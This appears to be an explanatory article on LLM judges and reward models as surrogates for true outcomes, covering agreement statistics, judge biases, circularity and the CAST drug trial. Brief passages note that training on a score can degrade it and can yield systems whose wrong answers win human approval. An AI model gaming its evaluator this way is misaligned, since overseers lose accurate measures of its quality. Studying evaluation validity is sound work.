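# LLM Judges and Preference Models as Surrogates for True Outcomes: Correlation, Validity and Drift

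## What judges and preference models measure, and what they stand in for

An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt or fine-tune to score or compare the outputs of AI systems. Developers train a preference model on human comparisons between answers so that it can give any single answer a numerical score. When they use those scores to train another model, the preference model is called a reward model. AI developers now routinely use scores from both judges and preference models to choose between versions of a product, rank rival systems and decide which behaviour training should reinforce.

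The teams usually care about something else, such as whether an answer solved the user's problem or what a specialist would conclude after reading it carefully. This is the outcome, written Y. A surrogate, written S, is a cheaper measure used in place of the outcome. Here, the surrogate is a score from a judge or a preference model. Evaluators can often get better, more expensive labels for a small sample. These are oracle labels if the evaluators treat them as the outcome or as the best available stand-in for it.

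### The support agent

The running example comes from Schultzberg (2026), *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*. A company wants to know whether a new prompt improves its customer-support agent, which is built on a language model. Before launch, the team runs the agent on a sample of tickets, and a judge decides whether each reply resolves the ticket correctly under company policy. The verdict, S, is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the ticket is truly resolved, with no hand-off to a human and no renewed contact from the customer within seven days. The average of S over many tickets is the pass rate, and the average of Y is the resolution rate.

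S and Y can differ on the same ticket. Suppose policy forbids a refund and the agent politely declines one. The reply is correct, so S = 1, but the customer writes again the next morning, so Y = 0. The data also differ, since the judge scores replies to sampled tickets while the resolution rate comes from live customers. Schultzberg points out that ordinary offline evaluation gives a team no shared unit on which to observe both.

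### How a judge produces a score

A judge takes text as input and outputs text, from which a short program extracts the verdict. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual formats: a single rating ("rate this from 1 to 5"), a classification ("is this response appropriate?") and, most commonly, a pairwise choice. For a pairwise choice, the judge receives a question and two candidate responses and states which is better, often after a written explanation.

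The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints an influential pairwise prompt written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge and lists the qualities to weigh (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail). It asks for a short explanation followed by a fixed code for "A is better", "B is better" or a tie. It also tells the model to disregard the order and length of the answers. These may still affect the verdict, so careful evaluators test whether they do. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026), for instance, shows the judge every pair in both orders.

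Judges of support agents tend to work from longer rubrics. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), the judge chooses one of five verdicts on task completion (success, partial, failure, appropriately transferred to a human, appropriately out of scope) and scores dimensions such as adherence to the prescribed workflow from 1 to 5. The contact-centre paper uses a similar scheme but determines the overall pass by a fixed rule rather than asking the judge for it. A conversation passes only if the completion verdict is a success, an appropriate transfer or a correct out-of-scope finding, workflow adherence is at least 4, and the judge found no invented actions.

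So S depends on a lot besides the model. A team that moved the adherence threshold from 4 to 3 would get a different pass rate from identical judgements. This rule also passes an appropriate transfer to a human, whereas Schultzberg's outcome counts any transfer as a failure. The workflow prompt restricts the judge to information the agent could see. That is fair to the agent, but a sensible reply that turned out to be wrong can still score well.

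Early judges were general-purpose models with a prompt. They favoured particular styles, lengths and positions, so developers began to fine-tune specialised judges. Singh and colleagues describe these as more robust to the common biases and able to match larger prompted models. For their experiments, they paired one correct and one incorrect solution to the same mathematics problem, so that every training example had an objectively right verdict, which support tickets seldom have.

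### How a preference model produces a score

The raw material here is a set of triples: a prompt, the answer a person chose and the answer that person rejected. The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a latent score r and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

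If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82, that a person will choose A.

Developers build a preference model by adding a small output layer to a language model. This layer converts the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single score. They then adjust the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the dataset. With the scores above, a comparison adds 0.20 to the loss if the person chose A and 1.70 if they chose B, in which case training also moves the two scores closer together.

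Preference comparisons determine only differences in r, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the slightly stronger result that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt changes no predicted preference. Scores of 4 on a refund question and 1 on a password question therefore do not show that the agent handled the refund better. Comparing two systems on the same prompts is safe because each prompt's constant cancels. Comparing this month's average score with last month's is unsafe when the tickets differ, because the constants may not cancel.

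The size of a gap is also easy to misread, because it reflects how reliably people prefer one answer, not how much better that answer is. If 99 of 100 raters slightly prefer the politer of two equally correct replies, the fitted gap is about 4.6. If one reply contains a serious error that only some raters notice, and 60 of 100 prefer the correct reply, the gap is only about 0.4. Meta added a margin term for the strength of each preference when training Llama 2, but removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

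A related type, the outcome reward model, learns from answers labeled correct or incorrect instead of from comparisons. It is trained to predict the probability that an answer is correct. This works where someone can check answers at scale, as in mathematics.

### Cost, speed and coverage

LLM judges can cost far less than human experts. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) had five LLM judges and six clinicians rate answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. A clinician's evaluation cost $9.17 per response, while the most expensive judge cost about $0.12, some 75 times less. That judge was also the best of the five, but its ratings were equivalent to the clinicians' on only four of eleven criteria, so the cheaper evaluation is not quite the same as a clinician's.

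*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that an LLM judge took 22 seconds per evaluation of medical-record summaries, while a clinician using the same nine-attribute rubric took about 600 seconds. Each automated evaluation cost about five cents. By comparison, *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for labelling by oncologists.

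Judges save less money when human labour is cheap or the judge is expensive. For a sentiment-labelling task, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) puts the cost per example at £0.41 for three crowd-worker labels and an estimated $0.36 for a commercial frontier model, so the saving is small. A self-hosted model cost at most about $0.0025 per example. Long outputs also cost more to judge. In *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate research papers, grading one submission with a judge cost about $66, still well below the cost of an expert.

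Coverage probably matters more than any single ratio. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) scored about 25,000 responses to compare five system configurations. At the Rwandan study's price for clinicians, one such comparison would cost roughly $230,000. Williams and colleagues add that a model's output is probabilistic, so a safe answer today does not rule out an unsafe one later, and checking has to continue after launch. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model tries, often over thousands of batches or more. No team of experts could supply that many scores, though training on a score can also make it a worse measure of the true outcome. The judge is also faster for the support agent, returning S the same afternoon, while Y takes at least a week.

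### The ladder of targets

What exactly does a judge's score stand in for? The answer differs between projects, and the candidates form a rough ladder.

| Rung | In the support example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge score | The judge passes the reply | Whether people would agree |
| Crowd preference | Paid raters pick the better of two replies | An error only a specialist would notice |
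| Expert verdict | A senior support worker checks the reply against policy | What the customer did next |
| Observed behaviour | No hand-off and no renewed contact in seven days | Customers who gave up, or came back on day ten |
| Long-run benefit | The problem stays fixed and the customer is better off | |

Each level can serve as the outcome for the one below it and as a surrogate for the one above. The crowd's choices, for example, are an obvious target for a judge, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they are not ground truth in the way labels in a mathematical dataset are, because a labeller may favour a confident answer even when it is wrong.

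*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared an LLM judge with ordinary human annotators on 522 support cases, using an expert auditor's labels as the reference. The judge came closer to the auditor than the annotators did on almost every metric, and worked about 15 times faster. If the judge had been checked against the annotators alone, some of its correct verdicts would have been counted as mistakes.

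Expert judgments are a better target, but experts disagree. In the Rwandan study, agreement between pairs of clinicians averaged a Cohen's kappa of only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Croxford and colleagues dealt with such disagreement by taking the median of seven evaluators' ratings. The median is steadier, but it still measures how a summary reads to physicians, not what happened to the patient.

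Measures of customer behaviour get closer to what a company wants. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes two from live deployment: a satisfaction question customers are asked straight after the interaction, and the self-service rate, which is the share of support needs resolved without escalation to a human. Both are still proxies. For example, a customer can be satisfied with a wrong answer until they discover it is wrong.

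The order of the upper rungs is debatable. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), also about a support agent, an offline judge helps select a candidate model for an A/B test (a randomised comparison on live users). If the test succeeds, people review a sample of production conversations, and the target is a critical error in fewer than 5 per cent of the segments reviewed. Human review is a further check after the behavioural result, which seems sensible where customers cannot easily tell good advice from bad.

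Y is therefore whichever labels a study uses as its reference, even if those labels are themselves a stand-in for the true outcome. Landesberg and Narayan took S from a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, and their oracle labels from another language model, GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much. The experiment is a fair test of their statistical method, and they say that in production the oracle would typically be human raters or business metrics. But a result that a score "predicts the oracle" means little unless the reader knows how close the oracle is to the true outcome.

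### Measurement, prediction and substitution

The same pass rate can do three different jobs, and evidence that it does one of them well is weak evidence for the others.

Used as a measurement, S scores whether the reply itself is correct under policy. The natural check is to have competent people answer the same question about the same replies, without considering the seven-day outcome. Their agreement with S can be measured at several levels.

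As a predictor, S carries information about Y. If 80 per cent of tickets that pass the judge are later resolved, but only 50 per cent of those that fail, the score predicts resolution, whether or not the judge was right about policy. The score does not have to affect resolution to predict it, and here the customer never sees the score. Landesberg and Narayan treat the judge score and the oracle label as two parallel measurements of the same response, and do not treat the score as a cause of the outcome.

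A judge can measure one quality precisely and still predict the true outcome poorly. Schultzberg had a judge rate how clearly news headlines told readers what they would get, and compared the ratings with clicks in 183 randomised headline tests from the archive of the website Upworthy. An estimated 93 per cent of the variance in the score changes was real difference rather than noise. Yet after correction for noise on both sides, changes in the clarity score accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variance in the changes in clicks. Schultzberg is open about the mismatch between clarity and clicks, but checking the clarity ratings more carefully would not have shown how large it was.

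As a surrogate, S replaces Y in a decision. The support team sees the pass rate rise under the new prompt and ships it without waiting for resolution data. Much the same can happen in medicine. According to *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, hospital governance bodies may consult rankings built on automated judge scores when they select models. This use has the strictest requirement, because the team needs to know that a change that raises S will also raise Y. A pattern across tickets under the old prompt does not establish this, since the new prompt may have raised the pass rate in a way that does not help customers. If the team ships without an A/B test, it also never collects the comparison of resolution rates that would reveal the mistake.

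## What it means for a judge to agree with people

Before relying on the pass rate, the support team might ask experienced staff to mark a few hundred of the same replies against the same policy. The team could then measure output-level agreement, which is how often the judge and humans agree about single outputs. The team could also have the judge and the staff rank several versions of the agent to measure system-level agreement, which is how closely the judge's ranking of systems matches the human ranking. High agreement at one level doesn't guarantee high agreement at the other.

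### The statistics and what they miss

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which the two verdicts match, and it depends heavily on base rates. If 90 per cent of replies are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 90 per cent of the time without catching a single bad reply. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept its overall proportions of passes and fails but assigned them at random. For the judge that passes everything, p_e is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. Another judge might fail 10 per cent of replies and also reach 90 per cent agreement. Its p_e would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and its kappa would be 0.44.

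Kappa can also mislead, because when one verdict dominates, a few disagreements can reduce it to zero. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), two people marked GPT-5's answers to open-ended mathematics questions from a Japanese school assessment. They agreed on 70 per cent of the answers, but their kappa was 0.00, which the paper attributes to this kind of imbalance.

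For graded scores, researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's rho applies the same calculation to ranks. Kendall's tau counts pairs:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs that the judge and the human put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties, the share of pairs in opposite orders is (1 − τ)/2, so a τ of 0.84 means that the judge and the human put 8 per cent of pairs in opposite orders.

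A constant shift in a judge's scores does not change any correlation. A judge that scores every reply one point below the expert correlates perfectly with the expert but never gives the same score. *Judging the Judges* (2024) compares such a judge to a very strict teacher, whose marks are wrong but whose class ranking may be right. This tendency to score low or high is called severity. It cancels out when a team uses the same judge to compare two prompts, but it invalidates any claim about the level of quality. Twelve essay judges had correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their severity differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000.

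A judge can also correlate well with people while reporting larger differences than they do. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge with one human rater on raw and LLM-refined versions of decompiled code, the program text that software reconstructs from a compiled file. The two ranked the versions similarly (rho 0.77), but the judge reported an improvement 2.8 times as large. With one rater and 20 pairs, it is unclear which of them was wrong. A team deciding whether an improvement is worth paying for would need to know its actual size.

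### What averaging removes and what it leaves

System-level agreement is often higher than output-level agreement because averaging cancels noise. Write the judge's score for one output as

S = q + b + e

where q is the score a careful person would give, b is the judge's bias towards the style of the system that wrote the output, and e is noise that varies independently from output to output. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point on a five-point scale. The average of n such errors has a standard error of 1/√n, so 1,000 outputs bring it down to about 0.03. The bias does not shrink at all, because it is in every output. If the judge overrates system A's style by 0.1 points, A's average stays 0.1 too high however many outputs the team scores.

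A judge can agree only weakly with people on single outputs and still rank systems well. If the true quality of a system's replies has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between judge and person on single replies is 0.5/√(0.5² + 1²), or about 0.45. But if system A is truly better than system B by 0.5 points, the judge's average scores for them differ by about 0.6. With 1,000 outputs from each system, judge noise gives that gap a standard error of only 0.045, so the judge ranks A first practically every time.

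Now suppose B is better by 0.05. The judge scores A 0.05 higher on average, and scoring more outputs only makes this wrong result look more certain. If the two systems are instead equally good, a standard significance test that accounts only for judge noise will show a significant advantage for A about 60% of the time with 1,000 outputs per system, and almost always with 10,000.

A judge's rank correlation therefore depends a lot on how far apart the systems are. Almost any judge can separate terrible systems from excellent ones. Comparing two prompts for the same model is much harder, and a high correlation measured on widely spaced systems is weak evidence that a judge can do it. Confidence intervals that account only for noise don't help either. When Landesberg and Narayan put ordinary 95 per cent intervals around raw judge scores, they contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions.

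The same pattern appears in real data. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and a group of LLM judges rated 300 samples of model behaviour. On single samples, the correlation between human and LLM ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging by model raised the correlation for guardedness to 0.78, but agreement on deference remained poor. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), Dietz, Zendel and colleagues cite a more extreme case from dialogue research, where automatic metrics ranked systems in exactly the same order as people did, but their agreement with people on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.

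### From MT-Bench to the 2026 studies

The claim that judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other goes back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-turn questions and collected answers from six models. Then 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, chose between pairs of answers, casting about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs in both orders, and if its verdict changed with the order, they counted it as a tie.

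GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 85 per cent of the time when ties were left out, and two humans agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. These became the famous figures, but with ties included they fell to 66 and 63 per cent. The 85 per cent comes from only 859 of 1,343 comparisons. The rest were dropped because GPT-4 or the humans called a tie, or because GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers was switched, and these are likely to be the closest pairs. Agreement also rose with the gap between the models, from 70 per cent for evenly matched models to nearly 100 per cent for very unequal ones. The test included many easy pairs, because the six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, to GPT-4 itself.

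Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated the exercise with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, agreement was around 85 per cent but kappa was about 0.48, a difference they call "kappa deflation". The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the percentage leaves out ties and the kappa apparently includes them. Zheng and colleagues reported agreement of 85 per cent without ties and 66 per cent with them. If chance agreement is 50 per cent without ties and 33 per cent with them, those figures convert to kappas of 0.70 and 0.49, so ties probably account for much of the deflation. A kappa that includes ties is still the better guide for a team whose close comparisons matter.

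Newer judges have improved little on MT-Bench. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a kappa of 0.45, and the best judge from 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.51. On JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, they scored 0.31 and 0.84. Judges seem to have become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but hardly any better at predicting which answer a person will like. Skill on one benchmark also transfers badly to another. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

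Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested both levels of agreement on the same data. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Five judges evaluated every comparison twice, once with the answers in each order. Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim registered the common expectation that output-level agreement would be low (median kappa below 0.6) and system-level agreement high (median tau above 0.8).

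| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Tau over nine systems | System pairs not settled the voters' way (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 16 |

Only the first half of the expectation held. The median tau was 0.67, which means a judge and the voters disagree about the order of 6 of the 36 pairs of systems. Two judges with a kappa of only about 0.3 still produced nearly the human ranking, so a judge with weak output-level agreement can, but won't always, rank systems well.

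The last column is close to a real-world version of the averaging example. It counts the pairs on which a judge did not reliably reproduce the voters' preference at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the 23 pairs, whereas eight pairs needed 50 or more human votes. A well-aligned judge is thus less noisy than individual voters. The other three judges still failed on at least a quarter of the pairs when more verdicts were collected, as one would expect if the cause is bias.

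The study is small, and a tau over nine systems is a coarse measure. Luna also ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain some of its poor results. But system-level agreement has also failed elsewhere. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), on marketing ideas, the rank correlation between judges and human panels was typically 0.35 or less, and changing the judge often reordered the models. In the Japanese school assessment, GPT-4o's marks correlated with human marks across models strongly in science (r = 0.90) and moderately in mathematics (0.60). The correlation was about zero for questions on the Japanese language, though there were few of them.

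### Search engines and circularity

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have argued about replacing human judgments for longer than researchers in most fields. They compare search systems on test collections, which consist of queries, documents and human labels for whether each document is relevant to a query. These labels are expensive, and an open-source tool called UMBRELA prompts a language model to produce them instead. UMBRELA did well in the 2024 retrieval-augmented generation track of TREC, a long-running series of shared evaluations. For the top 60 systems, Dietz and colleagues calculate a tau of 0.84 between the rankings based on UMBRELA's labels and those based on human labels.

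Dietz and colleagues object that this agreement holds only while the systems don't use the judge. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had already warned that a model which both retrieves documents and labels them would get an inflated score, possibly a perfect one. Dietz and colleagues call the general problem circularity. To simulate it, they re-ordered the 60 systems' result lists by UMBRELA's relevance grades, then scored the new lists against the human labels and again against UMBRELA's labels.

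Re-ordering improved the systems' scores under the human labels, so developers have a legitimate reason to build a judge into their product. But the two sets of labels now ranked about 18 per cent of pairs of systems in opposite orders, up from 8 per cent, and tau fell to 0.63. Among the top 20 systems, where claims to have beaten the state of the art are decided, tau was 0.44. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 under the human labels.

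This case is extreme because the simulation sorts the documents by the same grades that then score them, and most leaks are partial. But one system in the original TREC data did contain an LLM evaluator, and it scored 0.81 on UMBRELA's grades and 0.63 on people's. Something similar could easily happen to the support team. If the agent drafts three replies and a model like the judge picks one, the pass rate will rise by more than the quality of the replies, and the team won't see this in last year's check of the judge against staff. Dietz and colleagues recommend collecting fresh human labels and comparing them with the judge's, both label by label and through the system rankings they produce.

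Circularity also limits how much progress can be measured. If the judge's labels define what is correct, a system gets no credit for output that is better than the judge can recognise. Checking the judge on older, weaker systems would not reveal this limit.

### Why judges share their errors

Judges' mistakes are far from independent. If they were independent, a panel of judges would solve most of these problems. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and stronger dependence among the accurate frontier models, even across providers. The average of k equally noisy judges whose errors correlate at ρ is only as precise as the average of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.21, ten judges are therefore worth about 3.5 independent ones, and no number of extra judges could raise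 that above 4.8. Hossain and colleagues also found that in up to 28 per cent of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated votes from one model. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest judge's accuracy from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent.

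Some of this clustering comes from the questions. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges contradicted the human label on 38 items of one language-inference test, where fewer than one such item would be expected if errors were independent. A few very hard items could produce the same result, according to the paper. The human label may also be wrong. Three of Han and Kim's judges all disagreed with the voter on 15.8 per cent of comparisons, against 3.5 per cent expected from independent errors, but when a vote is eccentric, every sensible judge is counted as wrong. Documented biases also cause shared errors, and collecting more labels from the same judge does not remove them.

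Position bias is a tendency to favour the answer in a particular place, usually the first. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers and found that when the order was swapped, GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65 per cent of the time and Claude-v1 only 24 per cent. Newer judges do better, but MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger models that Yang and colleagues tested, still changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first position's share of wins departs from one half, and got values from 0.002 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.192 (Qwen 3 8B). Despite this bias, Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when they re-ran it, so repeatability is not evidence that a judge is right. Showing each pair in both orders removes most of the effect of position bias on averages, but doubles the number of judgements needed.

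Length is harder to deal with because longer answers are sometimes better. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by padding 23 answers with rephrased copies of their own list items, adding words but no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9 per cent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges (below 0.011), which suggests that the problem has largely gone. Yet Yang and colleagues appended a harmless fixed string to answers and still found a verbosity effect of roughly 0.13 in their stronger models, compared with 0.55 in the weakest. The two results are compatible, since a judge can be unaffected by length in ordinary answers and still favour padded ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its title with the 2024 paper, reports that the bias differs between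 model families, so a correction fitted to one provider's judge may not suit another's.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues saw GPT-4 give itself a win rate 10 per cent higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 25 per cent higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself and they drew no conclusion. A controlled experiment is hard to run because rewriting an answer in another model's style may also change its quality. Human votes on the same answers offer a partial check. Arena (2026), the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, reports that judges choose their own responses 70 per cent more often than humans do.

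The bias may depend more on a system's style than on who made it. In Han and Kim's data, the Opus and Sonnet judges overrated systems from their own maker, Anthropic, relative to voters, and ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine, while voters ranked it seventh. But Anthropic's Haiku underrated Anthropic's systems, and OpenAI's Luna overrated them more than any other judge did. Excluding judges made by the same company as a competitor is therefore sensible, but it isn't enough to remove the bias.

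This also limits what agreement between two judges can prove. When Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed, they matched the voters on 22 of 23 pairs and were both wrong on the other. Requiring agreement with Luna filtered out most of Luna's errors but left a verdict on only 8 of the 23 pairs. A team with no human labels cannot tell which kind of judge it has. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) argues that models can agree because of a shared bias or a habit of picking the same option.

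### The reply that people disagree too

Defenders of LLM judges often answer, fairly, that human raters are inconsistent too. Noisy labels limit any judge's measured agreement with them, so Han and Kim's low kappas, each measured against a single user's vote, partly reflect the voters' inconsistency. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge correlated with the average of 16 experts much more strongly than the experts correlated with one another.

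That comparison favors the judge, though, because an average of 16 people's ratings is much less noisy than one person's. Suppose each expert's rating is a shared view of quality plus personal noise, and any two experts correlate at 0.4. Another equally good expert would correlate with the average of the 16 at about 0.6. A judge that scored 0.6 against the average would therefore only match a single expert, although it would seem better when compared with the 0.4 between experts.

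A fairer test holds out one human at a time and compares that person and the judge with the remaining raters. When Yang and colleagues ran this test on PandaLM, a set of pairwise comparisons, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.75 and the humans 0.92. On part of another dataset, Judge's Verdict, the best judge scored 0.62 and the humans 0.56. So some judges match people on some tasks. The human baseline also varies. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) itself reports an average human–human kappa of 0.80, compared with the 0.56 above.

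The effect of disagreement on an evaluation can depend on its cause as well as its amount. According to *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, disagreements between human assessors usually don't change the result of an evaluation unless they have a systematic cause. When many people vote, much of their personal noise cancels out, but a single judge's bias affects all of its verdicts.

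LLM judges can agree with people about quality yet have trouble with different cases. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 open-weight judges with eight human raters on 1,600 news summaries. It fitted a statistical model that separates a summary's quality from the severity of its raters, then measured how far each rating deviated from the model's prediction. The larger judges' quality estimates correlated at 0.69 with those of the three expert raters, but the sizes of their deviations correlated at only 0.09. Across the full panels, judges had particular trouble with factual consistency, where 75 per cent of cases counted as hard for them and 51 per cent for people. The judges had at most 14 billion parameters, so the gap may be narrower for frontier judges.

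People may also agree with a judge because it has influenced them. When labellers on MT-Bench disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning. The labellers called it reasonable in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34 per cent. GPT-4 may have caught their mistakes. But Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who see a model's answer first tend to conform to it even when it is demonstrably wrong, so agreement reached after people see the judge's output is weak evidence that the judge is right.

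Even where the reply succeeds, it concerns only reliability, meaning whether another rater would give the same verdict. It can show that a judge is a reasonable replacement for a human rater, but not that either one's verdicts track the outcome. Staff and judge could agree perfectly that the declined refund was handled correctly, and the ticket would still count as unresolved. Both may also favor confident answers, and training can make this worse by producing systems whose wrong answers win human approval.

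## Surrogate endpoints in medicine and the conditions for trusting one

An LLM judge whose verdicts match those of careful human raters can still be poor at predicting which changes help customers. Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades. A clinical trial that measures deaths or blindness can take years and require thousands of patients, so many trials instead use a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement or physical sign, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that stands in for something the patient would notice.

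### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some people who survive a heart attack later have premature heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that these beats are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the beats effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients whose arrhythmias were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. No trial had checked whether the drugs reduced deaths. The case for them was an inference that, because the beats predict death, suppressing them should prevent deaths.

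The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested that inference. Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres, according to the registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes the patients as heart-attack survivors with at least six premature beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Each patient first went through a titration phase, in which doctors looked for a study drug that suppressed the beats on a portable heart recorder. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase. Doctors found a drug that suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them, and the trial randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo.

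This design favored the surrogate because every patient in the drug group had already shown the hoped-for change in S. A failure to suppress the beats therefore could not explain a bad result. After an average of ten months, the results for encainide and flecainide were as follows.

| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
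| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). That is about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The excess included deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

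Pratt and Moye note in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that these patients had only a moderate risk of arrhythmic death, so a defender of the surrogate could still have argued that they had little to gain. The investigators continued with moricizine and, as *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains, changed the entry rules to recruit patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. This second trial also ended early, because cardiac deaths were excessive in the first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit seemed unlikely.

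CAST showed that a measure can predict death well, as premature beats do, and still be useless or even harmful for choosing a treatment.

### How surrogates fail

Fleming and DeMets write that "a correlate does not a surrogate make" and describe four ways a surrogate can fail.

A surrogate may accompany the disease without being part of the process that harms the patient. A cream that cleared a measles rash, for example, would not treat the infection. A disease may also harm patients through several pathways, while the treatment affects only the one that involves the surrogate. The benefit is then real but smaller than the change in the surrogate would lead one to expect.

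A surrogate can also miss a treatment that works. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because some of their immune cells engulf bacteria without killing them. Researchers expected the drug interferon-γ to restore the killing, and first planned a trial with a placebo period too short to measure much besides that effect, but they lengthened it before the trial began. The drug cut recurrent serious infections by 70 per cent but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing, so the original design would have led them to discard an effective treatment.

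Finally, the treatment may affect the patient in ways unrelated to the disease process. Fleming and DeMets consider this the most plausible explanation in most cases. For example, sodium fluoride raised bone density in the lower spine by 35 per cent in a trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, but the women on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 among those on placebo. The researchers concluded that the new bone was brittle. In 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 per cent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent, and overall mortality rose by 1 per cent.

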